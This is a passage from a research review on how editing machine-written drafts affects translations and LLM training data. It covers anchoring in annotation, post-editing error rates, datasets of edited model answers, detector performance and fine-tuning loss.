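| Corrected RBG output | 84.42% | 87.87% |

The parsers were equally accurate against labels people had made from scratch, but each did much better against a key that annotators had made by correcting its own output. Turbo's apparent error rate fell from 17.71% to 10.84%, a reduction of about 39%. The annotators had kept many of its labels that people working without a draft would not have chosen.

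That could still be harmless if Turbo's labels were just as good, but the judges preferred the human-based version in 57–64% of the disagreements, depending on the parser and the kind of label. Their preference was strongest, at 74–85%, when an annotator had accepted a label that only one of the parsers had proposed. When both parsers had proposed the same label, the judges were almost evenly split on parts of speech and relations, and chose the human-based version 58% of the time on dependencies. So some of the closeness came from labels about as good as the human ones, and the rest came from mistakes that trained people had approved.

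Berzak and colleagues call this anchoring, a bias in which a value people have already seen influences their judgement. Anchoring is broader than priming because it affects what people consider correct as well as which words come to mind. Approving a label was easier than replacing it, so saving effort may also have contributed to the result. Still, experience and a requirement to check every word did not prevent the bias.

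### Which explanations survive

Editors stay close to the draft partly because of their instructions and partly because the draft is sometimes correct. Students who did full edits used more varied words than those who did light edits, and judges had little reason to object to many of the labels that both parsers proposed. But editors also kept inconsistent terms after researchers had told them to fix the inconsistency, and annotators approved labels that others judged to be wrong.

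The remaining explanations are priming or anchoring, and saving effort. These experiments can't separate them, because in every one the draft was still on the screen when the person wrote or corrected, and keeping it was the easier choice. Researchers could separate them by showing people a draft, removing it, and asking them to write the text themselves. Keeping the draft's wording would then save no typing, so any remaining closeness would come mainly from having read it. None of the experiments above did this, and none varied pay or deadlines.

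Several causes probably operate together. There is evidence of priming in tasks that involve no editing, so it would be surprising if it disappeared when people read a draft closely, but the size of its contribution is unknown. All the drafts came from systems older than today's language models. A more fluent draft contains fewer phrases that make an editor stop and think, which could keep the edited text closer to it. But if the draft's wording is also nearer to what a person would write, less of that closeness would be a problem.

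### Changing the annotation task

A developer can choose working conditions to address a particular cause. All the predictions here about annotators are inferences from evidence on translation and grammar labelling.

| Change to the task | Cause it addresses | Tested in the experiments above? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay by the hour | Saving effort | No |
| Ask for full editing | Instructions | Yes, in translation, with partial success |
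| Have annotators outline an answer first | Priming and anchoring | No |
| Use drafts from several models | None, but it spreads the traces | Partly, in grammar labelling |

Hourly pay removes the financial penalty for rewriting a paragraph, but not the mental effort, and it gives annotators who are satisfied with a draft no new reason to question it. If annotators stay close to the draft mainly to save effort, they should make more changes under hourly pay, especially slow ones. If they stay close mainly because the draft has primed them, the developer will mostly pay more for similar text.

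Asking for full editing should help with wording, but the dishwasher terms suggest that a general request to fix a problem doesn't always work. A developer could instead ask for a specific change, such as a new opening sentence. That would remove the openings the model uses most from the data, though annotators might all use the same replacement.

Writing an outline before seeing the draft would protect the content from the draft's influence more than the wording. An annotator who has already written down four points can see that the draft covers only two of them. One participant in Lai and colleagues' summarisation experiment wrote a summary before looking at the draft, but one person's habit doesn't show whether the approach works. Annotators may also become attached to their own first ideas, but that matters less for the variety of a dataset because different people have different first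 ideas.

Outlining also takes time. Google's researchers assumed that editing costs 60% as much as writing from scratch. If the same ratio holds for time, an outline that takes another 40% cancels the saving. Outlining would make more sense for advice or essays, where the choice of points matters most, than for short factual answers.

Using several drafting models would leave each annotator just as close to the draft, but different answers would be influenced by different models. In the grammar experiment, Turbo's score rose by 6.87 points when the answer key was edited from its own output, and by 2.13 points when the key was edited from RBG's. About 69% of Turbo's increase, and about 52% of RBG's, was specific to the parser that produced the draft. Mixing drafts would dilute this parser-specific part but not the effect of patterns the systems share. Meta already showed its annotators answers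 from two different models, though the benefit would be smaller if the models had learned from similar data or from each other's output.

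## Which errors editors leave in fluent drafts

A better draft contains fewer errors, but an editor may also miss a larger share of them. The number of errors in the finished text depends on both:

errors after editing = errors in the draft × share the editor fails to correct + errors the editor introduces

If an editor leaves half of the 20 errors in a draft uncorrected, 10 remain. If a more polished draft has 12 errors but the editor leaves three-quarters of them, 9 remain, so the better draft has helped very little. But a draft with fewer than 10 errors would end up with fewer than 10 even if the editor corrected none of them, unless the editor introduced new ones.

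### One editorial, two drafts

In *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) tested how a draft's fluency affects the people who edit it. They had GPT-5 translate 18 British newspaper editorials into French under two prompts. The first asked only for a translation. The second also asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure, natural-sounding French, and no calques, which are phrases copied piece by piece from English. "A paradigm shift is needed" became *Un changement de paradigme est nécessaire* under the first prompt and *Un véritable changement de cap s'impose* ("a real change of course is essential") under the second.

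Twelve master's students then edited one of the editorials, a 594-word piece on the future of the European Union. All were native French speakers with extensive training in translation but little in post-editing. The researchers randomly gave six of them the plain draft and six the idiomatic one, without telling them where the drafts came from, and asked for a full edit. Two experienced translators had already agreed on a list of errors in each draft, and each translator classified how the students handled those errors.

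The students barely changed the difference in vocabulary between the drafts. The idiomatic draft's type-token ratio was 5.6% higher than the plain draft's, and after editing it was still 5.5% higher (0.530 against 0.503, p < 0.0005). The earlier experiments on traces of the draft all used older systems, and this result suggests that editors also keep much of a recent language model's vocabulary. But nobody translated the editorial from scratch, so we can't tell from this experiment how far either version was from the French a human would have written without a draft.

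Editing removed most of the differences in sentence structure between the plain and idiomatic versions. On one measure, where a higher score means a structure further from the English, the plain version rose from 0.437 to 0.462 and the idiomatic one fell from 0.494 to 0.477. After editing, the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four structural measures, but with six texts in each group, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Scourneau and De Faria Pires suggest that students rearranged the most English-sounding sentences almost as far as French grammar allows.

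The table gives the average number of errors per student, calculated from both translators' published counts.

| | Plain draft | Idiomatic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
| Left untouched | 15.3 | 17.0 |
| Corrected successfully | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| Corrected partly or badly | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| New errors introduced | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| All problems after editing | 27.3 | 22.3 |

Students left 49.2% of the errors in the plain draft untouched, compared with 70.8% in the idiomatic one. They successfully corrected 30.6% of the errors in the plain draft and 15.6% in the idiomatic one. (The paper gives 15.2% because it divides one student's corrections by 31 errors instead of 24.) They also made fewer changes overall to the idiomatic draft, about 21 per text compared with 36 for the plain one.

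The numbers of errors left untouched, 17 and about 15, differ much less than the rates. The idiomatic draft even led to slightly fewer problems overall, because students who changed less also introduced fewer errors and made fewer faulty corrections. But these counts weight every error equally, and the translators sometimes considered the idiomatic draft's errors more serious.

Scourneau and De Faria Pires think the students trusted the fluent draft too much, or relaxed because it needed less rearranging. The editorial mentions a war that "has horrified European populations". The idiomatic draft said the war had deeply shocked *les opinions publiques* ("public opinion"), leaving out "European". The French sentence reads perfectly well without the word, and three of the six students didn't restore it.

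Another possible explanation is that the two drafts contained different errors. The second prompt told GPT-5 to avoid calques, which a trained translator can often recognise at a glance. If that prompt removed many of the easy errors, students would have missed a larger share of the errors that remained, even if they had read both drafts equally carefully.

The experiment is also small, with one text, one language pair and six students per draft. The paper reports no significance test for the rates. A rank test on the students' individual rates gives p ≈ 0.04, but the groups overlap. The share left untouched ranged from 29% to 77% with the plain draft and from 58% to 85% with the idiomatic one. Professionals might have done better than the students.

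### Reading the draft before the source

The rate for the plain draft matches an earlier result. In *Source or Target First?* (2022), Volkart, Girletti and colleagues had 20 master's students in Geneva edit a news article of about 540 words that DeepL, a neural system, had translated from English into French or Italian. The students had little or no practical experience of post-editing. They aimed for publishable quality but on average corrected only half of the errors their teachers had marked.

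Students may have left errors in because they often didn't look at the English source. For half of the article, the editing program showed the draft first, and students had to click to see the English. They spent an average of 57.8 seconds on each segment before clicking. Screen recordings showed that most of them started looking things up or editing before then, and some finished the segment before opening the English.

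For the other half of the article, the program showed each English sentence before its draft translation. Students spent 4.2 seconds on the English before opening the draft, about as long as reading it at normal speed takes. They corrected 50.5% of the errors, compared with 50.0% when the draft came first, though the data are still consistent with a benefit of up to about seven percentage points. The students may have read the English without comparing the draft to it closely, since reading a sentence is quicker than checking each part of its translation.

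Professionals don't agree on which text to read first either. In *Source First or Target First?*, an interview study with translators in Switzerland, ten said they read the source first when revising, nine read the translation first and three alternated. Those who read the source first said it helped them notice differences in meaning. This is plausible, but the results from the students in Geneva give it little support.

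### Better systems and professional editors

In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) gave 15 professional post-editors the same 99 lines of English, taken from news articles, a lease, an audit document and technical documentation. The Czech drafts came from 13 neural systems, including Google's and Microsoft's. Some documents came with a human translation instead, or with no draft. Another 17 professionals then reviewed the results and marked errors on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (critical).

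Editors changed less when the draft came from a system with a higher BLEU score. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the edited text scored 0.65 against the weakest system's drafts and 0.80 against drafts from the three systems whose output editors changed least. But a system's BLEU score had no significant relationship with the severity of the errors that reviewers marked in the finished text.

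The average severity was 0.51 per sentence for edited drafts, compared with 0.61 for documents that editors translated without a draft. One system, which translated whole documents instead of single sentences, had the lowest average after editing, 0.28. Its unedited output scored 0.83, so editing reduced severity by about two-thirds. Severity also varied widely by type of document, from 0.26 for the lease to 0.74 for the news.

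The result from Zouhar and colleagues contrasts with the experiment by Sanchez-Torron and Koehn, in which worse drafts from older systems led to worse finished translations. One reason may be that Zouhar and colleagues compared systems of similar quality, with eleven of the thirteen within five BLEU points of each other. Only one person edited each system's version of a document, so differences between editors could also have hidden a modest effect. The result is good evidence that a small improvement in BLEU won't reliably improve the edited text, but it is little evidence about the effect of large improvements.

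Google's comparison of ways to collect translations covered a wider range of draft quality. Editing removed a much smaller share of the major errors from GPT-4's German drafts than from the middling drafts, but the edited GPT-4 drafts were still better than the edited middling ones because they had started out better.

Editing can also change how systems rank. In Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026, *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*), annotators scored French translations of scientific abstracts from three neural systems before and after editing, with 100 as a perfect score. DeepL's drafts had the highest average, but after editing, the Systran texts averaged 89.68 and the DeepL texts 84.53. About a quarter of DeepL's errors affected the content, compared with roughly a tenth of Systran's. Most of Systran's errors were in language and terminology, and perhaps editors found them easier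 to notice. But with only 24 annotated texts across the three systems, the reversal could be due to chance.

### Visible and hidden errors

Some errors are visible in the translation itself. Someone who reads only the French can tell that a sentence about losing a railway train in one's thoughts is wrong. Other errors, such as a swapped pair of numbers or a missing "European", are hidden because the sentence still reads well. Readers can catch them only by comparing the sentence with the source or already knowing the facts. As systems become more fluent, they should make fewer visible errors, so hidden errors should make up a larger share of those that remain.

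In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether professionals catch such errors by planting 13 serious ones in drafts from NLLB, an open neural system. The texts were social media posts and biomedical abstracts, translated from English into Italian and Dutch. In one abstract, the researchers deleted a negation so that "no significant differences" became "significant differences". Six translators, three per language, edited the drafts without highlights. Eighteen others saw highlights on words that might be wrong, with six translators assigned to each of three highlighting methods. The table shows how often each group corrected the planted errors, with a range across the three methods for those who saw highlights.

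| Planted error | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Added text | 100% | 50–100% |
| Title translated literally | 83% | 100% |
| Wrong number | 67% | 83% |
| Reversed meaning of a verb | 67% | 67–83% |
| Wrong term | 67% | 50–83% |
| Names (two errors) | 50% | 67–75% |
| Missing negation | 50% | 33–50% |
| Swapped numbers | 17% | 33–67% |
| Wrong acronyms (four errors) | 4% | 29–46% |
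| All 13 errors | 44% | 60–63% |

Professionals working without highlights therefore left more than half of the planted errors in place, even though the English was next to the draft. They mostly missed details such as acronyms, which readers tend to skim. They caught somewhat more of the planted errors that had a larger effect on the meaning, but half of the translators still failed to correct the missing negation. The figure for each error comes from only six people, so the differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

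The system's own errors fit the distinction less neatly. Sarti and colleagues had other translators mark errors in a sample of the drafts and edited texts and classify them as errors of accuracy, style or language. When editors worked without highlights, editing reduced major accuracy errors by 45% (from 58 to 32, adding the averages for the two languages) and major errors of style and language by 69% (from 36 to 11). This difference would be expected if accuracy errors are harder to see.

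For minor errors, however, the order was reversed. Editing reduced accuracy errors by 32% (from 71 to 48) but style and language errors by only 9% (from 119 to 108). Editors may have noticed many small style flaws and decided they weren't worth fixing. The categories also only roughly match how noticeable an error is, since some accuracy errors produce obvious nonsense.

Whether an editor catches an error also depends on the editor's background. Minder and colleagues had two groups edit translations of abstracts about natural language processing, the field that develops language technology. The first group was 16 researchers in the field, who were encouraged to edit translations of their own papers, and the second was four people from translation and linguistics. In the 24 texts that both groups edited, the researchers left 68 of 353 draft errors unchanged (19%), and the second group left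 131 of 358 (37%). The drafts averaged 61.7 points, compared with 87.2 after the researchers' edits and 77.9 after the second group's.

A researcher checking a translation of their own abstract knows what it should say, so subject knowledge should help nearly as much here as it can anywhere. The translators may also have been following the usual advice to change only what is necessary. They changed about 7–11% of the text, depending on the system, while the researchers changed 14–24%. Despite the researchers' subject knowledge, omissions and overly literal phrases were among their most common errors, and the translators' versions were more faithful to the content of the source.

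### Whether highlighting errors helps

The translators who worked with highlights corrected 60–63% of the planted errors, compared with 44% for those without. One set of highlights came from a model trained to find translation errors, another marked words the translation system was uncertain about, and the third marked words that at least two of three other professionals had changed when editing the same drafts.

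The uncertainty method highlighted every planted error in both languages, but editors corrected only 60% of them. Highlighting a word doesn't show the editor what is wrong with it, and many highlighted words were correct. Several translators found the highlights distracting, and most said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The highlights didn't make editing consistently faster either.

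The wider counts of major errors are less encouraging. Again adding the averages for the two languages, the sampled texts had 43 major errors after editing without highlights, 38 with highlights based on other professionals' edits, and 60 and 58 with the two automatic methods. Each method had three translators per language, so individual differences could explain much of this variation. Still, the gain on planted errors is not enough to recommend highlighting.

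Uncertainty may also work better on planted errors than on real ones. The researchers replaced words the system had chosen with words it hadn't, and the system would tend to assign the replacements low probability. A language model can give a wrong date with high confidence, and uncertainty-based highlighting would then miss it.

### Errors in draft answers

Factual errors in fluent model answers presumably resemble the hidden errors in translations. An answer with the wrong year for a treaty reads as well as one with the right year. Annotators usually have no source text to compare it with, so those who don't look answers up may do worse than the professionals' 44%. Annotators who know the subject should do better, as the people who wrote the abstracts did. Even when the prompt includes a document to check against, the results from the students in Geneva suggest that annotators may not use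 it carefully.

A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which people corrected language-model answers containing known errors, although some may exist. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where doctors now edit machine-written notes of their consultations. *For the record*, a review of such tools, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. That is far better than any of the translation results, but misheard words often make a sentence look odd, and a doctor who was in the room knows what the patient said. The review also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

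*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a trial by Tai-Seale and others in which GPT-4 drafted replies to patients' messages. In the examples, physicians kept the draft's pleasantries but made substantive edits to the rest. This suggests they paid attention to the content, but it doesn't show how many errors they missed.

Other medical figures measure only how much physicians changed. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in 960 AI-written notes and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. An untouched note may have been correct, or the physician may not have read it closely.

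Developers who judge a model's drafts by how much editors change them face the same problem. A falling edit rate could mean that the model has improved or that its remaining errors are harder to see. The students who edited the idiomatic editorial made about 40% fewer changes than the other group, although their draft had only 23% fewer errors. At Baichuan, annotators edit an answer only if it falls short of the company's standard, so a convincing wrong answer might never be edited.

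A developer could test more directly whether fluency itself makes annotators less careful by planting the same factual errors in a plain and a polished version of each answer, then randomly giving each annotator one version. Some errors would contradict a document in the prompt, and others would require outside knowledge to catch. If fluency does have this effect, annotators should miss more errors in the polished versions. If they miss the same share in both, the higher rate for the idiomatic editorial probably came from the kinds of errors in that draft.

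## What has been measured on edited model answers

Researchers have published several large collections of edited answers, some with human-written text for the same prompts. Readers can use them to check a few of the predictions from translation, although none came from an experiment that randomly assigned people to edit or to write from scratch.

For *Beemo*, Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) collected edited answers for testing programs that detect machine-written text. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) paid professional writers to edit creative paragraphs and released the results as the LAMP dataset. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues had one group of annotators criticise model answers and another edit them. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes prompts and answers in 65 languages that volunteers wrote or edited.

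| Dataset | Editors | Edited drafts | Main instruction | Human text for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beemo | 25 experienced annotators, two lead editors | 2,187 answers from ten models | Change 20–40% and make it sound human | Yes, for every prompt |
| LAMP | 18 writers trained in creative writing | 1,057 paragraphs from three models | Improve it as you see fit | Yes, the published paragraphs behind the prompts |
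| HelpSteer3 | A separate pool from those giving feedback | 14,461 answers from various models | Follow the feedback | No |
| Aya | Volunteers | 65,270, mostly written by people | Improve quality and richness | Yes, but few drafts came from models |

The models that wrote the drafts all date from 2024 or earlier. In Aya, other volunteers had written 67% of the drafts, and only 12% were machine translations by the neural system NLLB. The rest came from existing datasets that people had converted into prompts and answers. Aya is therefore of little use for finding traces of a model, but it does show how instructions affect editing.

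### How much editors changed

The Beemo guidelines recommended changing 20–40% of each answer and told editors to reject a draft that needed more. On average, the editors changed about 70%. They reported that it was hard to stay within the range, and that rewriting a whole section could work better than fixing parts of it, particularly in summaries and open-ended writing.

One prompt asked which colours light up in the electronic game Simon, and the draft listed orange instead of yellow. The editor corrected the colour, but also reworded the sentence and added another explaining how to play. The translators who edited scientific abstracts changed only about 7–11% of the text. The two percentages come from different measures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that annotators edit draft answers more freely than translators edit draft translations. The Beemo editors also had instructions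 to make the text sound human, and their drafts came from fairly weak models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

Even so, Artemova and colleagues state that the core content stayed the same in heavily edited answers. They give no measurement of this, but the LAMP edits are consistent with it. The writers made about eight edits per paragraph, and the paragraphs averaged 205 words. Of these edits, 74% replaced text, 18% mainly deleted it and 8% mainly added to it. An automatic measure of similarity classed 70% of the edits other than deletions as preserving the meaning, though Chakrabarty and colleagues call their cut-off somewhat arbitrary. Editors who mostly reword and cut will keep many of the draft's choices about content, as critics of the translation comparison expect.

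Editors also differ. Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs and averaged 9.4, 6.3 and 6.0 edits per paragraph. All three objected to "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One shortened it to "The numbers stared back", one replaced it with an image of numbers racing upwards, and one deleted it. Editors can make texts more varied when they act on a fault, but whatever they all leave alone stays the same.

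For HelpSteer3, three to five annotators wrote feedback on each answer, and an editor then received the comments of the three who agreed most. Wang and colleagues didn't send editors the answers that most annotators had rated "perfectly helpful", which had little room for improvement, or those rated "not helpful", which needed a complete rewrite. They say the edits kept most of the original tokens, but don't give a percentage.

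Some HelpSteer3 editors at first ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. The researchers inspected samples and found that the people giving feedback were right much more often than these editors. They suspect that editors avoided noticing problems that would mean more work for them, whereas pointing out a major fault makes no extra work for someone who only writes comments. For 3,274 answers, the dataset has both one of these edits and a later edit that followed the feedback. The earlier edits shortened the answer by 122 characters on average, and the later ones lengthened it by 33. This is some of the better evidence that editors stay close to a draft to save effort, although the instructions for the two edits also differed. It also suggests having one person find the faults and another fix them.

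Instructions had a clear effect on length. Beemo's editors had instructions to remove repetition and the models' stock opening and closing sentences, and the edited answers were 15% shorter than the drafts. Aya's volunteers had instructions to enrich the text, and later to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and their edits made answers 25% longer on average. In HelpSteer3, edited coding answers grew by 35%, probably because editors added comments and handled more cases, while general answers grew by 2%.

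### How much of the draft remained

Beemo's prompts come from No Robots, a fine-tuning dataset in which people wrote all the answers, so each prompt has a human-written answer as well as a model's draft and an edited version of that draft. The drafts were longer than the human answers. The share of this extra length left after editing can be calculated as it was for translations, by dividing the edited answers' extra length by the drafts' extra length.

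The lengths are averages in tokens from Artemova and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Task | Human | Draft | Edited | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended writing | 225.5 | 305.6 | 278.1 | 66% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 26.7 | 83.3 | 60.9 | 60% |
| General questions | 89.1 | 186.3 | 128.4 | 40% |
| Summaries | 73.7 | 143.4 | 98.2 | 35% |
| Rewriting a supplied text | 240.6 | 250.3 | 242.7 | 22% |
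| All tasks | 153.3 | 216.3 | 184.2 | 49% |

In every task, the edited answers fall between the human answers and the drafts, as expected if drafts leave lasting traces. Open-ended writing has the highest share, which is consistent with drafts having the most influence where the prompt leaves the most open. But questions about a supplied text have the second-highest share, even though they leave little to decide. The figure for rewriting is unreliable because the drafts were only ten tokens longer than the human versions.

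The human answers and the edits came from different people, which may explain part of the remaining extra length. Suppose the editors would have written an average of 170 tokens from scratch. The share left would be (184 − 170) / (216 − 170), or about 30% instead of 49%. An editor may also have kept an explanation because it was useful. Length is a crude measure of the trace a draft leaves. Beemo's published averages don't include the vocabulary measures that translation researchers use, but the dataset is public, so anyone could calculate them for all three versions.

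The edit distances allow the same kind of comparison that Green and colleagues made. The average distance from the draft, apparently counted in words, was 199 for answers people wrote without it and 131 for edited answers, about a third less.

For LAMP, researchers took paragraphs from *The New Yorker* and other publications, had GPT-4o turn each one into a writing prompt, and gave the prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. This let them look for habits that were common in the models' paragraphs but rare in the published ones. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the models' paragraphs. All three models also overused phrases such as "a sense of" and "the weight of", although the prompt told them to avoid clichés.

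The researchers also looked for part-of-speech sequences that the models overused. For four of these, the paper gives the share of occurrences that the writers edited.

| Example of the pattern | Share edited |
|---|---|
| "a mix of pride and" | 54% |
| "with a mix of wariness and" | 45% |
| "a constant reminder of his" | 40% |
| "the weight of past grievances" | 27% |

The writers therefore left between 46% and 73% of these sequences untouched. The sequences were rare or absent in the published paragraphs, so these percentages are roughly comparable to the shares left in translation, which ranged from 7% to 70%. They are towards the top of that range, even though the writers were trained and their whole task was to improve style. Pay may have contributed, since they earned $100 per batch of 25 paragraphs however much they changed. But the researchers chose these sequences because the models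 overused them, so the draft's other features may have survived less often.

Experience with a model's drafts could help editors notice its habits. One writer told the researchers by email that "seem to" before a verb was very common in the excerpts, and that a plain verb was usually better. A translator who edits one text has little chance to notice such a pattern, while an annotator who edits a hundred drafts from the same model might learn to look for it or might get used to it.

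Beemo and HelpSteer3 also leave out drafts that needed no editing. A developer might include such drafts unchanged in fine-tuning data, so the average answer in that data could keep more of the model's wording than the edited answers in these datasets do.

### Whether detectors recognise edited answers

Artemova and colleagues tested 33 detector configurations on the human, draft and edited answers. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen machine text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. An AUROC of 50% is equivalent to guessing, and 100% is perfect separation. The table shows how well five detectors separated each kind of text from the human-written answers.

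| Detector | Draft | Edited by a person | Edited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability (Qwen2-7B) | 87.8% | 78.0% | 81.3% |
| Binoculars | 83.9% | 61.2% | 78.2% |
| MAGE | 73.7% | 64.1% | 65.4% |
| AIGC MPU | 70.5% | 50.7% | 62.7% |
| OpenAI RoBERTa-base | 67.0% | 49.1% | 50.0% |

The first two detectors use language models to measure how predictable the text is. The other three are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine text. The researchers conclude that expert editing evades detection. That fits the last two rows, but the log-probability detector still rated the edited answer as more machine-like in 78% of pairs.

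Entropy, meaning how uncertain a language model is about each next token, may separate the texts even better. With Qwen2-7B, it scored 10.4% on the drafts and 17.7% on the edited answers. Scores that far below 50% mean the detector consistently ranked the texts the wrong way round, though the researchers treat entropy as no better than guessing. Reversing its ratings would give 89.6% and 82.3%, higher than any other detector in the comparison. Choosing the direction after seeing the results makes the method look better, but chance alone couldn't produce scores this extreme with more than 2,000 texts of each kind.

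These results only roughly indicate how much of the draft remains. A detector can separate edited and human answers for reasons unrelated to the draft, because different people wrote them and the edited ones are longer. Language models usually predict later words more easily than early ones, so a longer text can look more machine-like whoever wrote it. A detector can also miss traces of the draft because it processes one answer at a time, so it wouldn't detect that a thousand answers make the same three points in the same order.

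Most detectors separated edited answers from raw drafts about equally well whether the editor had changed 20–40% of the text or 60–80%. This suggests that detectability does not measure how much of the draft is left, because the heavily edited answers would then have been much easier to tell from raw drafts.

Most of the detectors recognised GPT-4o's edits more easily than the human ones. This matters for Meta's procedure, in which annotators could ask the model to revise its own answer. However, GPT-4o's versions of the open-ended answers averaged 116 tokens, compared with 306 for the drafts, and varied little in length, as if a limit had cut them off. The comparison between human and model editors is therefore weaker than the one between human-edited answers and drafts.

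### Whether editing improved the answers

Before the main LAMP project, eight writers edited 200 paragraphs and described each problem in their own words. The researchers grouped their 50 or so labels into seven kinds of fault:

- clichés
- unnecessary exposition, which states what the reader could infer
- purple prose, or overelaborate writing
- poor sentence structure
- lack of specific detail
- awkward wording
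- inconsistent tenses

Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits in the main project, sentence structure for 20%, exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The writers chose "Other" for only 10 of 8,035 edits. A rater who marks only errors of fact or grammar would miss most of these faults.

The writers scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. After adjustment for how generous each writer was, the drafts averaged about 4.5 for fiction and slightly over 5 for non-fiction, with no significant difference between the three models. Writers made fewer edits to drafts they had scored higher, averaging 10.2 edits for drafts rated 2 and 2.4 for drafts rated 10. The scores after editing are weak evidence of improvement because the writers were judging their own work.

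A blind ranking is better evidence. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of 200 paragraphs they had not seen before: the draft, a writer's edit, and an edit by the model that had written the draft. Three people judged each set. The writer's edit came first 65% of the time, and the draft came last 60% of the time. Agreement between the judges was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the judges had worked as editors with the same list of faults, which may have made them favour text that avoided those faults.

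In half of the paragraphs, the model had to find the faults itself, and in the other half it rewrote passages that a human writer had marked. Its edits had an average rank of 1.99 in both halves, where lower is better. In the second half, the drafts averaged 2.47 and the writers' edits 1.53, so the model achieved only about half of the writers' improvement even when a person had marked the faults. An annotator who points out a problem and lets the model fix it may therefore improve the text much less than one who writes the correction. This is inferred from creative writing and 2024 models, and later models may rewrite better.

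The ranking shows that professional editing improves a draft, but not that the result is as good as text written from scratch, because the published human paragraphs were not ranked. They would also have been a demanding comparison, since *The New Yorker* selects its fiction and the annotators' ordinary writing is not selected this way.

Aya provides only indirect evidence on quality. Longer prompt-and-answer pairs had somewhat higher approval from other volunteers, with a correlation of 0.27, and edited answers were longer. But that correlation explains about 7% of the variation in approval, and longer answers may differ in many other ways.

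### A direct comparison

In all these datasets, different people, or people with different instructions, produced the edited text and the human text, which is the main obstacle to comparing them. An experiment could remove it by having the same annotators write and edit. For example, 60 annotators could work on 120 prompts, divided equally between factual questions, summaries, advice and creative writing. Each prompt would receive five answers written from scratch and five edited ones, for a total of 1,200. Each annotator would write ten answers and edit ten drafts, assigned at random, and would never see the same prompt twice.

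The researchers would pay annotators by the hour and set the same goal for editing and for writing from scratch, so that neither pay nor the goal affected one task more than the other. Annotators could leave a good draft unchanged or discard a bad one. The researchers would keep every answer, because dropping the easiest and hardest drafts would change the result. They would also need screen recordings to check that nobody writing from scratch had used a chatbot.

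People who edit the same draft will share some of its wording. Most prompts in a training dataset receive only one answer, so it matters more whether answers to different prompts share the model's general habits. To separate these effects, the five editors could all receive the same draft for half of the prompts, and each receive a different draft from the same model for the other half. Extra similarity in the first half would show the influence of a particular draft, and similarity that remains in the second half would reflect the model's general habits.

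Researchers could then compare the two kinds of answer on several measures:

- **Time and quality.** Fact-checkers would count errors and readers would choose between answers, without knowing which ones had started as drafts.
- **Wording.** The phrase count proposed earlier would use half of the prompts to find phrases and the other half to count them.
- **Content.** For each prompt, raters would list the points in every answer. Five answers make ten pairs, and the measure would be the average share of points that a pair has in common.

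The researchers could analyse the results with a mixed-effects model, as Green and colleagues did. They would count phrases in 300 answers of each kind. If a phrase appeared in 5% of the answers written from scratch and 15% of the edited ones, the counts would be 15 and 45, a clear difference. If the figures were 5% and 7%, the counts would be 15 and 21, which could easily be chance, so the researchers would need to combine many phrases to find a small effect.

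If editing is harmless, the edited answers should be at least as accurate and as popular as the others, and should not contain more of the model's phrases. If editing leaves lasting traces, those phrases should be more frequent even in edited answers that readers like just as much. If translation is a poor guide, the overlap in content should grow much more for advice and creative writing than for summaries. At 20 minutes per answer, the work would take 400 hours. At $20 an hour, the average pay of Beemo's editors, that would cost $8,000, plus the cost of the ratings.

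## What a model learns from edited text

Draft wording that remains in edited answers may make a model trained on them worse, but it may also be harmless or even make the answers easier to learn from. The effect depends partly on which tokens change the model most and partly on which model wrote the draft.

### Kept and edited tokens in the loss

Developers often divide the fine-tuning loss given earlier by the number of tokens in the answer to get a per-token average. For example, an annotator might produce a 200-token answer by keeping 180 tokens of the draft and replacing 20. The model being trained might give each kept token a probability of 0.8 and each replacement token a probability of 0.05.

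| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 180 | 0.22 | 40.2 | 40% |
| Edited | 20 | 3.00 | 59.9 | 60% |

The average loss is about 0.50, and a tenth of the tokens account for 60% of it. This seems to favour editing, because the model has most to learn from the edits the developer paid for.

However, the edits' share of the loss overstates how much they change the model. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. For each token in the example, training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave the token. This is 0.2 for a kept token and 0.95 for an edited one. The kept tokens contribute 180 × 0.2 = 36 and the edited ones 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the edits supply about 35% of the total upward push.

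Both shares depend on the assumed probabilities. If the model gave the kept tokens a probability of 0.95 instead, the edits would account for 87% of the loss and 68% of the push.

### Drafts from the same model or another one

When a model is trained on edited versions of its own drafts, the updates from the tokens it wrote tend to cancel out. Suppose it gives a word a probability of 0.8 and writes 1,000 drafts. The word appears in about 800 of them, and training on each one raises the word's score by 0.2, for a total of 160. The other 200 drafts have a different word in its place, and training on each one lowers the first word's score by 0.8, also for a total of 160. Unedited drafts would on average teach the model nothing, so any consistent change would have to come from the edits.

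This holds only if the drafts are ordinary random samples from the model and training hasn't yet changed the model much. If a developer keeps the best of several drafts or makes sampling less random, training pushes the model to become more certain of what it already tends to write.

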